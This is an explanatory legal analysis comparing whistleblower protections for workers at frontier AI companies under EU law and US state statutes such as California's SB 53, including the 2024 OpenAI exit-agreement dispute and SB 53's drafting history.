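# Whistleblower protection for frontier AI workers in EU and US state law

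## Why AI laws protect insiders, and which laws are compared

Whistleblower law forbids employers from retaliating against workers who report wrongdoing or danger. A report that the law covers is called a protected disclosure. Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, lawsuits and any other harm that an employer inflicts because the worker reported. Most whistleblower law applies across industries, including hospitals, banks and software companies. Over the past few years, legislators in Europe and the United States have extended existing laws or written new ones to cover a very small industry, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models.

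The European Union relies on its existing general whistleblower law, Directive (EU) 2019/1937 (the Directive), which has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. In the United States, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) contains whistleblower rules for AI developers, and Connecticut and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, has no comparable whistleblower protections, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Workers there rely on section 740 of the state's labour law, which applies to private employers of every kind.

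### What regulators cannot see

Laws single out AI workers for protection because of the information they hold. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Before it releases a new model, it must publish a report on the model's features and risks. It must report a critical safety incident (one of a short list of serious events, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone) to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It must also send that office summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). The law prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic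 risk, unless the company made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

All of these duties depend on facts inside the company. An official who reads a framework cannot tell whether staff ran the tests it promises. An incident that the company keeps quiet about may leave no trace outside, and a model that only employees use has no customers who might notice a fault. California does not license models or send inspectors; the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the bill called its approach "very light-touch" and centred on transparency. The law therefore relies heavily on companies reporting truthfully, and the engineer who ran a test, or whose manager told her to skip it, knows whether the company's report is true. For this reason, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), treats the whistleblower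 rules as a way to enforce the transparency duties.

The published documents can also be too loose for an outsider to test. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card on the leading companies, reviewers found that safety frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision authority. Illinois will try to fill part of this gap by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out that neither California nor New York requires this. Audits should catch some of what officials miss, but they happen only once a year, and an auditor who has never heard of a failed test may not know to ask for it.

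### OpenAI's exit agreements and the complaints of 2024

A dispute at OpenAI brought the problem to legislators' attention. On 17 May 2024, Vox described the agreement that OpenAI put before departing staff, and Simon Willison (2024), a programmer and blogger, quoted the key sentences. The agreement contained nondisclosure terms, which forbid revealing confidential information, and non-disparagement terms, which forbid criticism even if it uses only public facts. The ban on criticism lasted for life, and merely acknowledging that the agreement existed violated the agreement. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned, which was likely worth millions of dollars.

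Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised publicly, saying that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision (Pixel Envy, *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). Vox then obtained internal documents, and Gizmodo reported that they showed Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the equity terms. A signature does not prove that he had read the clause, but it made his apology harder to accept.

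According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), OpenAI backed down on 23 May and told former employees that it would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from the non-disparagement terms and promised to remove the language from its exit papers. The terms still applied in mutual agreements, where the company had also promised not to disparage the employee.

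Twelve days later, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The letter argued that AI companies know a great deal about their systems' capabilities and risks that nobody else does, and have only weak duties to share it with governments. Until effective oversight exists, it argued, staff are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the company itself. It added that ordinary whistleblower law did not protect them enough, because it focuses on illegal conduct and many of the risks that worried them came from conduct that was legal.

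They asked the companies for four commitments:

- to drop non-disparagement agreements that cover risk-related criticism, and not to punish such criticism through vested equity;
- to provide a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an expert independent organisation;
- to let staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, so long as trade secrets stay protected;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

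The last of these is the most contentious, and the signatories qualified it by accepting that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process once one exists. Part of their legal complaint is now out of date, at least in California, where a misleading statement about catastrophic risk now violates the law. Ordinary whistleblower law therefore protects an employee who reports such a statement to the authorities.

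Meanwhile, one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates investment markets. The SEC has no specific mandate over AI, but it has rules against nondisclosure agreements that discourage employees or investors from taking concerns to regulators. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that the whistleblowers urged the SEC to enforce those rules in a letter dated 1 July 2024. Their lawyer told reporters that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but The Washington Post could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*).

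Senator Charles Grassley (2024), an Iowa Republican, wrote to Altman on 1 August asking whether OpenAI had rewritten its agreements, how many employees had asked permission to talk to federal authorities, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced. He also cited press reports that OpenAI had rushed safety testing of GPT-4o to meet a launch date. A spokesperson had already denied that the company cut corners (Press Herald, *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff*, 2024), but outsiders had little means of settling who was right.

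Besides voiding the non-disparagement terms, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns. In the October 2024 text (OpenAI, 2024), the company promises no retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, even if the concern proves unfounded, and leaves staff free to report to any agency that enforces the law. Its anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, dates from April 2024, before the scandal. The post announcing a revision in January 2026 (OpenAI, 2026) lists the California Attorney General's Office, which the 2024 text did not name, among the agencies that staff may approach. The addition is probably a response to SB 53, which had taken effect eleven days earlier and makes the attorney general one of the main recipients of reports. Staff may still reveal trade secrets only in protected disclosures.

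These concessions are real, but they are one employer's promises, and the employer can revise them. Other companies had done less. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found major gaps in governance, including in whistleblowing policies, among the companies ranked below Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### Four questions for any whistleblower law

A statute that replaces such promises has to specify who may report, what they may report, to whom, and what remedy they have if their employer retaliates. LawAI refers to these by the legal terms personal scope, material scope, channels and remedies.

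Suppose a contractor who tests models for dangerous behaviour discovers that a developer dropped a test it had promised in its framework. She tells a journalist and loses the contract. The law can help her only if it protects contractors, treats a dropped test as a proper subject for a report, allows reports to the press, and gives a court or agency the power to provide a remedy. California law probably doesn't meet two of these conditions, since LawAI reads SB 53 as leaving out contractors and giving no explicit protection to public disclosure.

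Reports made through these channels can also be confidential or anonymous. In a confidential report, the reporter gives a name and relies on the recipient, who promises not to pass it on. An anonymous reporter gives no name but could still be identified from other traces they leave.

OpenAI's 2024 policy offers both confidentiality and anonymity. The company treats concerns as confidential "to the extent possible", which leaves room to share a reporter's name when an investigation requires it. It also accepts anonymous reports through the Integrity Line and forbids staff from trying to identify the people who make them. However, the policy offers feedback only to people who leave a name and contact details. SB 53 is stricter because it requires large developers to accept anonymous reports and still send the reporter monthly updates. In practice, this requires something like a numbered mailbox,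 where both sides can write without a name.

Anonymity may also offer little protection in a small team. If six people ran the evaluation that a report describes, management could easily guess who wrote it. LawAI expects that companies will often be able to work out who reported, especially if only safety staff may use the channel, and notes that SB 53 does not explicitly bar them from trying. OpenAI's own rule is better than the statute on this point.

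### Which companies the state laws reach

The state AI laws apply to frontier developers, meaning people or companies that train, or start to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 computing operations. California's law, as quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A machine that performs a billion billion operations a second would need a little over three years to reach 10^26. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the later rounds of training that adjust a model's behaviour. The EU's threshold for its most heavily regulated models is ten times lower, at 10^25.

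A large frontier developer is a frontier developer with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. California, Connecticut and Illinois forbid any frontier developer to retaliate against protected employees, but require only large ones to run an anonymous internal reporting process. The thresholds may change, because California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the definitions.

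Companies seldom publish how much computing power they used, so any list of who meets the tests is partly guesswork. In October 2025, Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported analysts' estimates that only a few models had crossed the computing threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major laboratories to follow soon. The law firm Kilpatrick (2025) cited a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about ten models would cross it by 2026. As of 26 January 2026, LawAI still counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one.

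LawAI's count is out of date and was arguably too narrow from the start. In December 2025 Anthropic had already described itself as a frontier AI developer and published a framework to comply with SB 53, which requires one only from large developers. AESOP Academy (2026) reported that OpenAI followed in May 2026 with a document that maps its practices to SB 53 and to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute found that by July 2026 Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had also published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached.

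The sensible working list for October 2026 is therefore OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The first four easily meet the revenue test. xAI probably does too, because at least the Illinois act counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, although LawAI left xAI out of the large group in January. None of this proves any particular model's operation count, because a company may publish a framework out of caution. Better evidence should arrive in 2027, when Illinois begins requiring every large frontier developer operating there to file a disclosure statement and publishes a list of those that file.

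### The laws and their dates

The laws differ in legal form as well as age. An EU directive requires each member state to write it into national law, so a worker in Paris relies on a French statute. The American laws apply directly. SB 53 placed its whistleblower rules in California's Labor Code, next to section 1102.5, an older law that protects employees in every industry who report violations of law.

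| Law | Legal form | Status on 7 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Directive | EU directive, applied through each member state's national law | In force; has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026 |
| SB 53 (California) | State statute on frontier AI, with whistleblower rules in Labor Code sections 1107 to 1107.2 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| SB 5 (Connecticut) | Frontier AI provisions within a wider state statute on online safety | Signed 27 May 2026; frontier provisions in force since 1 October 2026; internal reporting process due by 1 January 2027 |
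| SB 315 (Illinois) | State statute on frontier AI | Signed 6 July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | State statute on frontier AI, amended in March 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Section 740 (New York) | General state labour statute | In force; broadened in January 2022 |

Connecticut's ban on retaliation took effect a week ago, but large developers have until January to open the anonymous reporting process for their safety staff. In Illinois, safety staff will get both the ban and the process in the new year.

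## The European Union protects anyone who learns of a breach through work

The European approach treats workers mainly as a source of information for enforcement. According to the Directive's first recital (one of the numbered reasons at the head of an EU law), people who work for an organisation, or deal with it through their work, are often the first to know about threats to the public interest, but fear of retaliation keeps many of them silent. The second recital describes their reports as an early part of enforcement, giving authorities the information to detect, investigate and prosecute breaches.

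Recital 37 of the Directive calls for protecting the "broadest possible range" of people whose work gives them privileged access to information about breaches and who may suffer for reporting it. Job title is a poor basis for deciding who these people are. A safety researcher may know that a model failed a test, but so may the contractor who ran the test or the accountant who saw the company cancel the repeat to save money. The Directive therefore protects employees, contractors, shareholders and job applicants, among others. A resentful engineer's evidence can be as good as a conscientious one's, and recital 32 makes the reporter's motives irrelevant to whether they are protected.

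Recital 36 of the Directive justifies protection by the reporter's economic dependence on whoever controls their work. This reasoning excludes customers and bystanders, who have no job to lose. Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone complain to a national authority about an infringement, but Article 87 protects them from retaliation only through the Directive, and therefore only if they learned of the infringement through work.

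The European Commission similarly says that AI whistleblowers point to violations that might otherwise go undetected and help its AI Office find them early. The office supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, and its powers make it unusually dependent on tips. It can demand documents from a provider, but Article 91 of the AI Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires each request to specify what information the Commission wants. Like the auditors in Illinois, officials therefore have to know what to ask for. The Act also lets companies that build on a model file complaints and a scientific panel issue alerts, but both usually see the provider from outside.

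Evidence that insiders' information improves enforcement comes mostly from other industries. In their guide to the Directive, Koivula (Future of Life Institute) and Koch (AI Whistleblower Initiative, AIWI) cite the SEC's whistleblower programme, which has helped recover more than $6.3 billion in monetary sanctions since 2010. Unlike the AI Office, the SEC pays whistleblowers rewards, so the figure is good evidence that insiders have valuable information but weaker evidence that protection alone will persuade them to report it.

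### From the AI Act to a worker's claim

Suppose an engineer in Dublin finds that her employer has left the AI model she works on badly secured against theft. It is a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, the AI Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models, which carry extra safety duties. Article 55 of the Act requires adequate cybersecurity for these models, so her employer has probably breached it. But Article 55 does not stop her employer from dismissing her for reporting the breach.

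Article 87 applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the AI Act and to the protection of the people who make them. The legislators wrote no special regime for AI workers. The official reason for Article 87 is in recital 172, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87* prints beside the text and which states that people who blow the whistle on such infringements should have protection under EU law.

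They needed to do so because the Directive does not cover all EU law. It covers ten policy areas, among them product safety, consumer protection and data protection, and an annex lists the relevant EU laws in each. It also covers fraud against the EU budget and breaches of internal market rules. The AI Act did not amend the annex to include itself. Its full title names the nine laws it amended, and the Directive is not among them. The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022, by contrast, contained a clause like Article 87 and also amended the annex. The omission matters in countries whose statutes copy the annex, because no change to the annex prompts them to add the AI Act to their own lists.

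Under Article 113, the AI Act applies in general from 2 August 2026, with exceptions for particular chapters. Its bans on certain AI practices began on 2 February 2025, and the duties of general-purpose model providers began on 2 August 2025. Article 87 is in Chapter IX, which has no exception, so it began on the general date. Model providers therefore had legal duties for a year before EU law expressly protected people who report breaches of them.

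This order had some logic. The AI Office's powers to demand documents and evaluate models are in the same chapter as Article 87 and took effect on the same day, as did the Commission's power to fine model providers. But a worker can lose her job over a report long before any authority can act on it, so protection and enforcement did not have to begin together.

The AI omnibus, a regulation of 8 July 2026 that simplified and delayed parts of the AI Act, did not change this arrangement or the wording of Article 87. Recital 40 of the final text published by the Council of the EU (2026) restates 2 August 2026 as the general date of application and postpones only the main rules for high-risk systems, such as AI used in recruitment or medical devices. Those rules now begin on 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

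The omnibus did change which breaches a worker could report. It delayed the high-risk rules for recruitment tools until December 2027, so someone who finds that such a tool lacks the required risk controls will have no breach to report before then, unless another law requires the same controls. Frontier developers gain little from this delay, since their duties for general-purpose models stayed in force. The omnibus also banned AI systems that generate intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and those that generate child sexual abuse material. From 2 December 2026, an engineer can report a breach of the AI Act itself if their company releases an image generator that readily produces such material and lacks reasonable safeguards against it.

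Article 19 of the Directive requires member states to ban retaliation. Under settled EU case law, a directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private employer, so the engineer in Dublin sues under the Irish statute that implements the ban.

It is unclear whether a worker could rely on Article 87 directly against her employer. The AI Act is a regulation, and regulations can bind private companies without any national law. A lawyer might argue that Article 87 gives the Directive's rules the same force. But those rules are addressed to governments, so an employer could reply that Article 87 imposes no obligation on it. The provision is two months old, so courts have had little time to consider the question. The answer would matter most in a country whose whistleblower statute omits the AI Act.

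### Reporting before the protection began

The AI Office opened a reporting tool for insiders on 24 November 2025, a little over eight months before Article 87 applied. The tool accepts anonymous reports from people with a professional connection to a provider. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission's warning that workers had no legal protection if an employer retaliated against them for breaking a nondisclosure agreement to report a potential breach of the AI Act. Confidentiality was the main safeguard until Article 87 applied, as Pingen (2026) explains in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, but it gave workers no grounds to go to court if their managers guessed who had made the report.

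Some reports were better protected because the same facts also breached a law that the Directive already covered. The Commission, quoted in the Law Society Gazette's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025), said this overlap might occur in product safety, consumer protection, privacy and personal data, and information security. An engineer who found that a company had trained a model on medical records without a lawful basis could report a breach of data protection law, and the Directive protected that report whatever the status of the AI Act. A tester who found that a chatbot toy could injure children could rely on product safety law.

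The overlap was smallest for the dangers specific to frontier models. A provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents to the AI Office. A provider that skipped an evaluation of whether its model could help someone build a weapon would breach the AI Act but probably no data protection or consumer law. Some security failures would also breach EU rules on network security, depending on the company and the service.

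AIWI, which advises insiders at AI companies, thought the Commission's position too cautious. Its *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) argued that the AI Act is itself a product safety law, so the Directive covered it from the start. (AIWI disclosed that it had given the AI Office limited advice on its whistleblowing tool.) The argument has some appeal because much of the AI Act uses the methods of product regulation, including conformity assessments and market surveillance. But it is hard to reconcile with the Directive's text, which covers product safety through the laws listed in its annex, and the AI Act is not one of them. Rules about manufactured products also fit general-purpose models poorly.

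A lawyer might have a stronger argument under the Directive's internal market clause, which does not depend on the annex. The AI Act's purpose, set out in Article 1, includes improving the internal market. But most of the laws in the annex also serve the internal market, and if the clause covered them all, listing them would have had little point. The Commission's reading was probably right, and it was also safer to publish, since an insider who relied on AIWI's theory could have lost her job if a court rejected it.

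The old dates still matter for people who reported early. Suppose an employee used the tool in March 2026 and her employer dismissed her in September. She could argue that Article 87 was in force when the employer retaliated. The employer could answer that the Directive did not cover her report when she made it. Neither Article 87 nor Article 113 contains a transitional rule for this situation. If the breach is continuing, the simplest precaution is to report it again after 2 August.

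National statutes may protect insiders more than the Directive requires, and in at least two countries an insider was probably better protected during those eight months than the Commission's warning implied.

### Ireland, France and Germany

Ireland is the clearest case, and it matters because several American developers, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, run their European business from Dublin. Section 62 of the Irish parliament's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* applies the country's whistleblower statute, the Protected Disclosures Act 2014, to reports of EU AI Act infringements and to the people who make them. The Department of Enterprise's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 (Commencement) Order 2026* brought the section into operation on 31 July, two days before Article 87 of the EU AI Act began to apply.

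Section 62 refers to the whole AI Act, so it covers breaches of the rules on general-purpose models, even though the Commission, not an Irish authority, enforces them. The engineer in Dublin does not have to show that an Irish regulator could have acted on her report. Section 64 of the new Act makes it an offence for regulators' staff to reveal confidential information, but exempts protected disclosures.

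Most of this protection probably existed already. The 2014 Act protects workers who report a danger to health or safety, or a failure to comply with a legal obligation other than one in their own contract. A breach of the AI Act is such a failure. Section 62 is still worth having, because a worker deciding whether to risk her career shouldn't have to rely on an inference her employer's lawyers will contest.

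France's general whistleblower statute, the Sapin II law of 2016, took its current form when a reform came into force in September 2022. It covers information about a crime, a threat or harm to the general interest, or a violation of EU law, among other things. Because the statute does not limit "EU law" to a list of specific laws, it covered the AI Act's duties as each of them began to apply. An employee in Paris who reported a banned AI practice in the spring of 2025 could therefore claim protection more than a year before Article 87 took effect, provided she met the statute's other conditions, including acting in good faith and receiving no direct payment for the report.

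Germany's whistleblower statute, the Hinweisgeberschutzgesetz of 2023, itemises what a worker may report. Section 2 covers all criminal offences, as well as breaches punishable by an administrative fine if the rule broken protects life, health or workers' rights. For most other breaches, it lists the subjects covered, such as product safety, data protection and the security of information technology. This list follows the Directive's annex fairly closely.

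Such a list has to be updated as other laws change. When Germany adopted new cybersecurity legislation in December 2025, parliament had to correct one cross-reference in item (q), as Forum Verlag's *Aktuelle Gesetzesänderungen* (2025) records. The AI Act is a bigger change because it covers a new subject. Germany's implementing statute, the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), is dated 22 July 2026 and opens with a new law on AI market surveillance and innovation. Unless that statute or another amendment has added the AI Act to the list, a German worker has to fit her report under an older entry.

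In many cases a worker in Germany could rely on the existing entries in the law's list. A dangerous AI system in a machine is a product safety matter, and a breach that threatens health may qualify if it carries a fine. A missing evaluation of a general-purpose model is harder to fit under any entry. The worker would then ask the court to read the entries broadly, since German courts must interpret national law in line with EU law as far as its wording allows. That limit could decide the case, and an itemised list leaves a judge less room for interpretation than the French formula does.

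A developer with staff in France, Ireland and Germany would therefore face a different argument in each country over the same breach. An employee in Paris would rely on a general clause, and one in Dublin on a section written for the purpose. An employee in Munich should ask a lawyer which item on the German list applies before she sends anything.

### Twenty-seven laws above one floor

The main objection to the European approach is that protection differs between countries. The Directive requires protection for anyone who learns of a breach through work, but 27 national laws implement it, and an insider has to read the right one to know how well she is protected. The problem is worse in AI than in most fields, because teams in several countries may work on one model, while the AI Office supervises it for the whole Union.

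Defenders of the Directive reply that it sets a minimum standard. Every member state must prohibit retaliation, open reporting channels and protect the people on the Directive's list. Article 25 allows states to give whistleblowers more protection and forbids them to use the Directive as a reason to cut existing protection. On this view, France's general clause is a success because it goes beyond the minimum. The minimum is also an improvement on what came before. When the Commission proposed the Directive in 2018, it found that only ten of the then 28 member states had comprehensive whistleblower laws.

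The reply is convincing about differences between national laws that meet the EU minimum, but it doesn't address the situation of workers whose country's law falls short. According to Koivula and Koch's summary, the Commission's 2024 report on the national laws found that several member states needed to improve their rules, including the two parts a whistleblower most depends on, which are what people may report and protection against retaliation. By July 2025 every member state had adopted a law, but the Commission had not confirmed that the laws fully complied. Koivula and Koch also expected that some countries might be slow to extend their laws to the AI Act.

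The EU can punish states that fall short, though slowly. The deadline for writing the Directive into national law was 17 December 2021, and most governments missed it. On 6 March 2025 the Court of Justice ruled against five of them and ordered each to pay a lump sum:

| Member state | Lump sum |
|---|---|
| Germany | €34 million |
| Czech Republic | €2.3 million |
| Hungary | €1.75 million |
| Estonia | €500,000, plus €1,500 for each further day of delay |
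| Luxembourg | €375,000 |

The penalties were substantial, but the judgments came more than three years after the deadline, and the money goes to the EU budget. A worker who lost her job in the meantime gets none of it. She could sue her government for failing to implement the Directive, but she would have to prove a serious breach of EU law and a direct link between that breach and her loss.

The judgments also concerned states that had failed to adopt and notify complete laws on time, which is easy to prove. The treaty's fast route to a fine covers states that do not notify the measures that transpose a directive, but the duty to cover the AI Act comes from a regulation. If a state's statute leaves out the AI Act, the Commission would therefore probably have to bring an ordinary infringement case, in which the Court normally imposes a fine only if the state ignores a first judgment.

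Amending the Directive might work better than more litigation. Article 27 required the Commission to report by 17 December 2025 on how the national laws were working, and to consider whether to bring more EU laws within the Directive's scope. It is unclear whether the Commission has published that report. Adding the AI Act to the Directive's annex would be a small amendment. Every country whose whistleblower law lists the EU laws it covers would then have a specific entry to add by a set deadline.

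## American states chose between AI-specific rules and general whistleblower law

The Directive mostly protects people who report breaches of law. American legislators spent more time on a harder case, the worker who finds a grave danger that breaks no law. California addressed this case with a special rule for AI developers, and Connecticut and Illinois adopted versions of it. New York put a similar rule in its frontier AI bill but later removed it, leaving AI workers under general labour law.

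### The case for a special rule

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5, protects only reports of illegality. That covers most serious problems in older industries, where a chemical engineer who reports a leaking valve, for example, can usually cite a regulation that forbids it. But an AI engineer who learned in early 2025 that her company was about to release a model that could help a novice make a pathogen probably could not have cited any law that the release would break.

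Three advocacy groups, Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, based their case for SB 53 on this gap. They sponsored the bill, which Senator Scott Wiener carried. (California allows outside groups to sponsor a bill that a legislator carries.) Their letter appears in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis prepared for a hearing that April. They argued that in established industries a safety hazard is likely to violate some law, so existing whistleblower law protects the person who reports it. They called AI a "nearly unregulated industry" where dangerous behaviour might be legal. They proposed extending essentially the same protection to people who report material risks of catastrophe or false statements about a company's safety practices.

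Confidentiality agreements make the gap more serious, the sponsors added, because they often forbid nearly every disclosure that the law doesn't explicitly protect.

The committee argued that insiders' technical knowledge lets them recognise risks that other people would miss. That reasoning could support a rule limited to safety specialists, but the draft the committee was analysing covered every employee.

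All of this is convincing about California, but much less so about whistleblower law in general. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation that investigated the bill's history, compared SB 53 with federal laws for aviation, cars and railways and found that those laws protect reports of safety hazards whether or not the hazard is illegal. California's own health care whistleblower law does the same for unsafe conditions in hospitals, and New York's section 740 does so for certain dangers to the public. Wiener told the Public Press that SB 53 was the first law he knew of to protect reports about safety practices that might be legal. It may be the first for AI, but California could also have protected such reports by workers in every industry by adding dangers to section 1102.5.

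### The case for existing law

The Connecticut Business & Industry Association (CBIA) argued most openly against AI-specific rules. After the legislature passed Senate Bill 5, CBIA vice president Chris Davis said in *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* (2026) that Connecticut already had strong laws against retaliation. He said a separate regime for AI "could lead to confusion, duplication, and unintended consequences" for employers in technical and competitive fields. CBIA also feared the bill would set a precedent for giving every new technology its own employment rules, so that employers would lose the benefit of one technology-neutral law.

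A general law also has advantages for workers. A worker faced with two overlapping statutes has to find out which one covers her, and the two may differ on whom she should tell and what she must believe to be protected. An employer could also argue that by passing a narrow law, the legislature meant to leave out the workers it doesn't cover. A general law avoids these problems, and it will cover the next dangerous industry without legislators having to anticipate it.

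The argument depends on what existing law covers, and Connecticut's coverage is doubtful. The state's main whistleblower statute, section 31-51m, chiefly protects employees who report suspected violations of law to a public body. Another statute protects some employee speech on matters of public concern, which might include a warning about a dangerous model, but a worker could not be sure how a court would weigh her speech against her employer's interests. Connecticut therefore had much the same gap as California. The burden on employers is also light because, as CBIA itself says, the new rules cover only frontier developers. CBIA's concern about precedent is more serious.

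In New York, the office of Assemblymember Alex Bores, the frontier AI bill's sponsor, also made this argument, defending the removal of the bill's whistleblower section by saying that state labour law already covered most of it. He had a better case than CBIA, because section 740 protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law.

A labour statute that never mentions AI would also be harder for the federal government to overturn than an AI act, an advantage that neither CBIA nor Bores seems to have raised. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the US attorney general to sue to overturn state AI regulations, according to the Public Press. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the White House was also urging Congress to override them. If Congress overrode SB 53, including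 its whistleblower chapter, Californians who report dangers that break no law would be back where they were in 2025, while section 740 would probably survive. This is a prediction about statutes that Congress has not written, but it is a reason for a state not to put all its whistleblower protection into its AI act.

### How SB 53 changed between March and September 2025

SB 53 was Wiener's second attempt, after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. According to the Public Press, SB 1047 would have protected employees, contractors, advisers and board members who reported a risk of serious harm.

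Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. At first the bill mainly contained whistleblower rules and a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents came later. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as amended on 27 March, differed from the signed law in several ways. The terms of the signed law given below come from a summary by Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum (*Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*).

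| | Draft of 27 March 2025 | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Those that had trained a foundation model with at least $100 million of computing | Those that train a model with more than 10^26 operations |
| Workers | All employees and corporate officers, plus contractors and unpaid advisors who work on risk | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
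| Scale of harm | More than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or over $1 billion, from a single incident |
| What a worker may report | A critical risk, or false or misleading statements about managing it | Any violation of the act, or a catastrophic risk that endangers public health or safety in a specific and substantial way |

The law became broader in some respects. The casualty threshold fell by half, and workers gained the right to report any violation of the act. Because the act forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, that right covers most of what the March draft protected separately.

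The class of workers shrank sharply. The March draft already contained the phrase "assessing, managing, or addressing the risk", but there it decided which contractors and unpaid advisors counted as employees. Ordinary staff counted whatever their job. In the signed law nearly the same words limit the employees, and the contractors and advisors have gone. (The March clause also referred to "covered models", a term that the draft never defined. The drafters had probably carried it over from SB 1047.)

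The Public Press dated the narrowing to amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025, in the last days of the session. One amendment also excluded harm from lawful activity of the federal government. As the bill moved through the legislature, the maximum fine for catastrophic incidents fell from $10 million to $1 million, and a provision on third-party audits was dropped. The final bill also departed from the June recommendation of an expert panel convened by Newsom, which was to protect employees, contractors and third parties alike.

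Nobody has publicly taken responsibility for the wording, and the legislature doesn't publish a record of who proposes amendments. When the Public Press asked for documents, the Senate Rules Committee released letters to other committees in which opponents objected strongly to the early whistleblower provisions. It withheld any direct communications with Wiener or his staff under an exemption that allows withholding but doesn't require it. Wiener said he could not recall the details of the end-of-session rush, and his spokesperson said the office could not name the people involved. His staff acknowledged talks with TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, and said Anthropic, which later supported the bill, had provided "technical assistance".

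Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the sponsoring groups, told the Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the economic and reputational harm from protecting insiders who might reveal proprietary information. He thought the concern was reasonable, arguing that if too many people qualified for the protections, many more might use them unfairly against their employers. The sponsors therefore looked for a balance between public safety and trade secrets.

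Gandhi's account is good evidence that companies lobbied on this subject. It's reasonable to infer that the lobbying produced the September definition, but no published document proves it. His argument for the definition is weaker, because both the March draft and the signed law protect reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, none of whom would normally publish a trade secret. Even the March draft would not have protected an employee who leaked a model's source code to a newspaper.

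Two early supporters criticized the narrowing of the law. The Signals Network, which helps whistleblowers in the technology industry, called it concerning. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a transparency group, said the law had been "winnowed down" to certain people in certain parts of a company.

SB 53 protects reports made "before or after" harm occurs, as Wiener said when asked. An employee may report if she has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, which can exist before any harm occurs. She may also report a violation of the act that has hurt nobody, such as a misleading safety statement. The Public Press was therefore wrong to conclude that, apart from predictions of catastrophe, the law protects workers only once someone has been hurt. It based this on the list of critical safety incidents, where three of the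 four kinds involve actual harm. That list determines which employees the law covers and which events a company must report to the state, but it doesn't limit what an employee may report. Rosenberg's complaint that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage would follow is also overstated, because she needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists.

The September amendments still seriously weakened the bill's protections, though in a more specific way than the Public Press described. A product engineer outside the safety team who learns that her company has ignored its published framework can report it under section 1102.5, because ignoring the framework now violates state law. But if she learns of a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, neither statute protects her for reporting it, even though the sponsors originally wanted the bill to protect such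 reports.

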